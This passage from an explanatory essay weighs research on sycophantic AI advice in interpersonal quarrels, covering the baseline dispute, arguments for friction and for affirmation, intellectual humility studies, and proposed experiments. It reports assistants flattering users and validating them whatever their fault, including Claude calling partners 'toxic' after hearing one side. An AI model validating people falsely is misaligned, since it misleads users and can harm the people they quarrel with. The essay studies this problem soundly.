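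They concede that people close to the advice seeker might answer differently, since a friend has a relationship to protect and has to live with the consequences. They call it "an open question" whether friends would differ from the models more or less than strangers did. Some of the young people Wan and Hwang interviewed said that their friends always took their side, which suggests the gap between friends and the models could be smaller.

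Both sides have a point about how often people validate each other, but that doesn't determine when validation is correct. If friends were as flattering as chatbots, the models would look more normal, but a user who had hurt someone would still get a false answer. The check with online workers has a similar limit, because those workers were strangers, like the Reddit commenters, and could make the same mistakes.

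The dispute over the baseline also has little effect on the results of the experiments with people. Participants in studies 2a, 2b and 3 were randomly assigned to groups, so the differences between the groups don't depend on how Reddit users or friends would have replied. Deciding whether those differences are bad does require a baseline, and study 3 didn't have one.

### The case for friction

Some psychologists think people lose something when an adviser makes a quarrel easier to bear. Anat Perry, a social psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, wrote *In defense of social friction* (2026), a commentary that *Science* published alongside the study. Its abstract reads "sycophantic AI distorts social judgments and behaviors". In Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, Perry says the flattery is subtle, feels good, and reaches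 people more the more they use a chatbot. Myra Cheng told Stanford she worries that people will lose the skills they need for difficult social situations.

"Distorts" is a strong word for the live chats, since calling a judgment distorted requires a more accurate one to compare it with. The word fits the vignettes better. None of the experiments measured social skills, so the concern about losing them is a prediction.

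*Against frictionless AI* (Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht, 2026) argues that friction, the experience of difficulty in pursuing a goal, helps people learn and gives their efforts meaning. It often comes with frustration and corrective feedback. In relationships, friction includes having to compromise, listening when one would rather talk, and hearing that one is wrong. Good friends and partners help people see their errors, but a sycophantic companion doesn't. Working through friction together also gives two people a shared history that strengthens their relationship.

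Zohar and colleagues propose an inverted U, in which a moderate amount of friction is best and too much overwhelms people. They make exceptions for people such as an 85-year-old widow with no family or friends, who loses little if an AI companion never corrects her. An adolescent still learning to form friendships, however, could lose a great deal.

Most of the cited evidence is about learning and work. For example, people understand and remember material better if they have had to struggle with it, and the inverted U comes from studies of how meaningful people find effort. Nobody has shown that quarrels follow the same curve, or where on it a typical conversation with a validating or disapproving assistant would fall.

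The argument does add that repair can be worthwhile even for people who weren't at fault, which the worked example leaves out. In the Christmas quarrel, a user who had done nothing wrong might still call the sister-in-law, because she is grieving and they will see each other again next year. Of the three items behind repair intention, "I should do something after this incident to make it better" fits this user well, but the item about changing certain aspects of oneself doesn't. A lower score on the first could be a loss for almost anyone, while a lower score on the second is a loss mainly for people who needed to change.

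The value of friction also doesn't fully support replacing a flattering assistant with an accurate one. If people grow by working out for themselves what they did wrong, and by hearing it from the person they hurt, an assistant that quickly tells them who was wrong also takes away some of that effort. On this view, an assistant would do better to suggest a question for the user to ask the other person than to judge the quarrel.

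### The case for affirmation

Some people blame themselves too readily. Such a person might apologize whenever a friend is in a bad mood, and rate their own conduct in a quarrel at 2 out of 7 when a fair observer would give it a 5. If validation raises their rating to 3, the rating becomes more accurate. For this user, a validating reply such as "You did what's right for you" may be true.

People seem to differ in how willing they are to make amends after a quarrel. In study 3, Cheng and colleagues found that age and the personality trait of agreeableness were related to repair intention even after accounting for which assistant participants had talked to. The same half-point shift could therefore help someone who blames themselves too much but mislead someone who doesn't. The study didn't measure excessive self-blame, so it can't show how many participants were of each kind.

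The stakes are higher for people who are being mistreated. Someone whose partner has convinced them that they cause every argument may badly need an outsider to tell them otherwise, and an assistant that faulted them could send them back to apologize to the person hurting them. In such cases false blame could easily do more than six times as much harm as false approval, and above that ratio validating everyone is better than the 80% adviser in the worked example. Study 3 excluded abuse, so its results don't apply to these users.

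But an assistant that always validates would also validate people who mistreat their partners. They can describe themselves as the injured party, sometimes sincerely, and the assistant can't check. When Claude called users' partners "toxic" or "gaslighting" after hearing only one side, some of those users may have needed to hear it, while others may have used it against a partner who had done little wrong. An assistant can lower the risk by asking about specifics, such as threats, fear or control over money, before it comments on either person's character.

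Feeling understood might make people more willing to admit mistakes. In Science Trends' *The Interpersonal Side Of Intellectual Humility*, the psychologist Harry Reis describes research that he and three colleagues published in 2018. They reasoned that people who feel understood and valued by those close to them have less need to inflate their opinion of themselves.

Three experiments varied how understood participants felt. Some participants wrote about a time when someone close to them had been responsive or unresponsive. Others were asked to list either two or ten kind things their partner had done in the past week. Two are easy to think of, but most people struggle to find ten and begin to wonder whether their partner appreciates them.

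Each experiment measured self-inflation differently. College students compared themselves with the average student on 23 traits, adults estimated their share of 26 household chores, and a third group saw the answers to 13 trivia questions and then stated what they would have guessed. People who were led to feel understood rated themselves less favorably against others, claimed less credit for chores, and were less inclined to think they had known the answers all along. In a two-week diary study, students also described themselves as more open to opposing views on days when they felt understood.

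These experiments share a weakness with study 3. They compared people who felt appreciated with people who felt unappreciated, so the difference could come from neglect making people defensive. They also didn't measure apologies or behavior in a conflict.

Other studies partly fill that gap. *Intellectual humility is reliably associated with constructive responses to conflict* (Koetke, Schumann and colleagues, 2024) found that people who recognize they might be wrong respond more constructively and less destructively to conflicts with friends, relatives and colleagues. *Intellectual humility in romantic relationships* (Jongman-Sereno, Reich and colleagues, 2025) drew on responses from both partners in 74 couples and found that couples with intellectually humbler partners fared better. *A Tri-Factor Model of Relationship-Specific Intellectual Humility* (Davis, Lemay and colleagues, 2025),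 a conference poster based on 498 people, links such humility to respect, care and safety within a particular relationship. These are associations, and a good relationship could produce both the humility and the calmer arguments.

Users feel more understood by a validating assistant, so it should make them humbler if the same process works with chatbots. But in the three-week trial, they were no humbler than users of the neutral assistant, and the trial was large enough to make a benefit above a d of about 0.15 unlikely. Being understood by a partner who knows one's faults may matter more than being understood by software.

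The research by Reis and his colleagues also concerns feeling understood and valued, which doesn't require agreement. A partner can understand why someone lost their temper and still think they should apologize. The findings therefore support a warm, attentive assistant more than one that tells users they were right.

### Separating warranted from unwarranted validation

To tell good validation from bad, an experiment would need a judgment of who was at fault in each quarrel that doesn't come from the assistant or from the user alone. This is easy to get for imagined quarrels. The Reddit data that Cheng and colleagues prepared for study 1 included about 2,000 posters whom the community had blamed and about 2,000 whom it had cleared, but the vignettes used only people who had been blamed. Researchers could give half of the participants a quarrel in which the poster was blamed and the other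 half one in which the poster was cleared, then randomly assign validation, criticism or a neutral reply within each half.

To study real quarrels, researchers would need accounts from both people and any messages from the time. Several judges could read everything without knowing which assistant the user would get, and rate each person's share of the fault. Their ratings would often differ, and the researchers should keep those differences instead of forcing a single verdict. If the judges split evenly, no answer from the user is clearly wrong.

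Users would rate their own conduct before and after the chat, on the same scale as the judges. The main result would be whether the advice moved their ratings closer to the judges' ratings or further away. Researchers should also report the three repair items separately.

Average repair intention would matter less than the gap between people who were at fault and people who weren't. Suppose the average starts at 5 for people at fault and 4 for the others. Advice that lowers everyone's score by half a point leaves the gap at one point. Good advice might produce averages of 5.5 and 3.5, which doubles the gap. If the groups are equal in size, the overall average stays at 4.5, so researchers who looked only at that number would conclude that the good advice had done nothing.

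Such a study would have to be larger than study 3. If answers varied as much as they did there, a study of about 1,800 people, half of them at fault, would have an 80% chance of detecting that the gap between validation and criticism was half a point larger in one group than in the other. To learn about people who blame themselves too readily, the researchers would also have to measure that tendency beforehand and recruit enough people who have it.

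No ethical study could randomly assign people in abusive relationships to an assistant that tells them they are at fault. Researchers could instead have specialists in domestic abuse write accounts from the points of view of the person being mistreated and the person responsible, then test whether assistants respond differently to the two. This would put no one at risk, but it would not measure how the advice affects the people who receive it.
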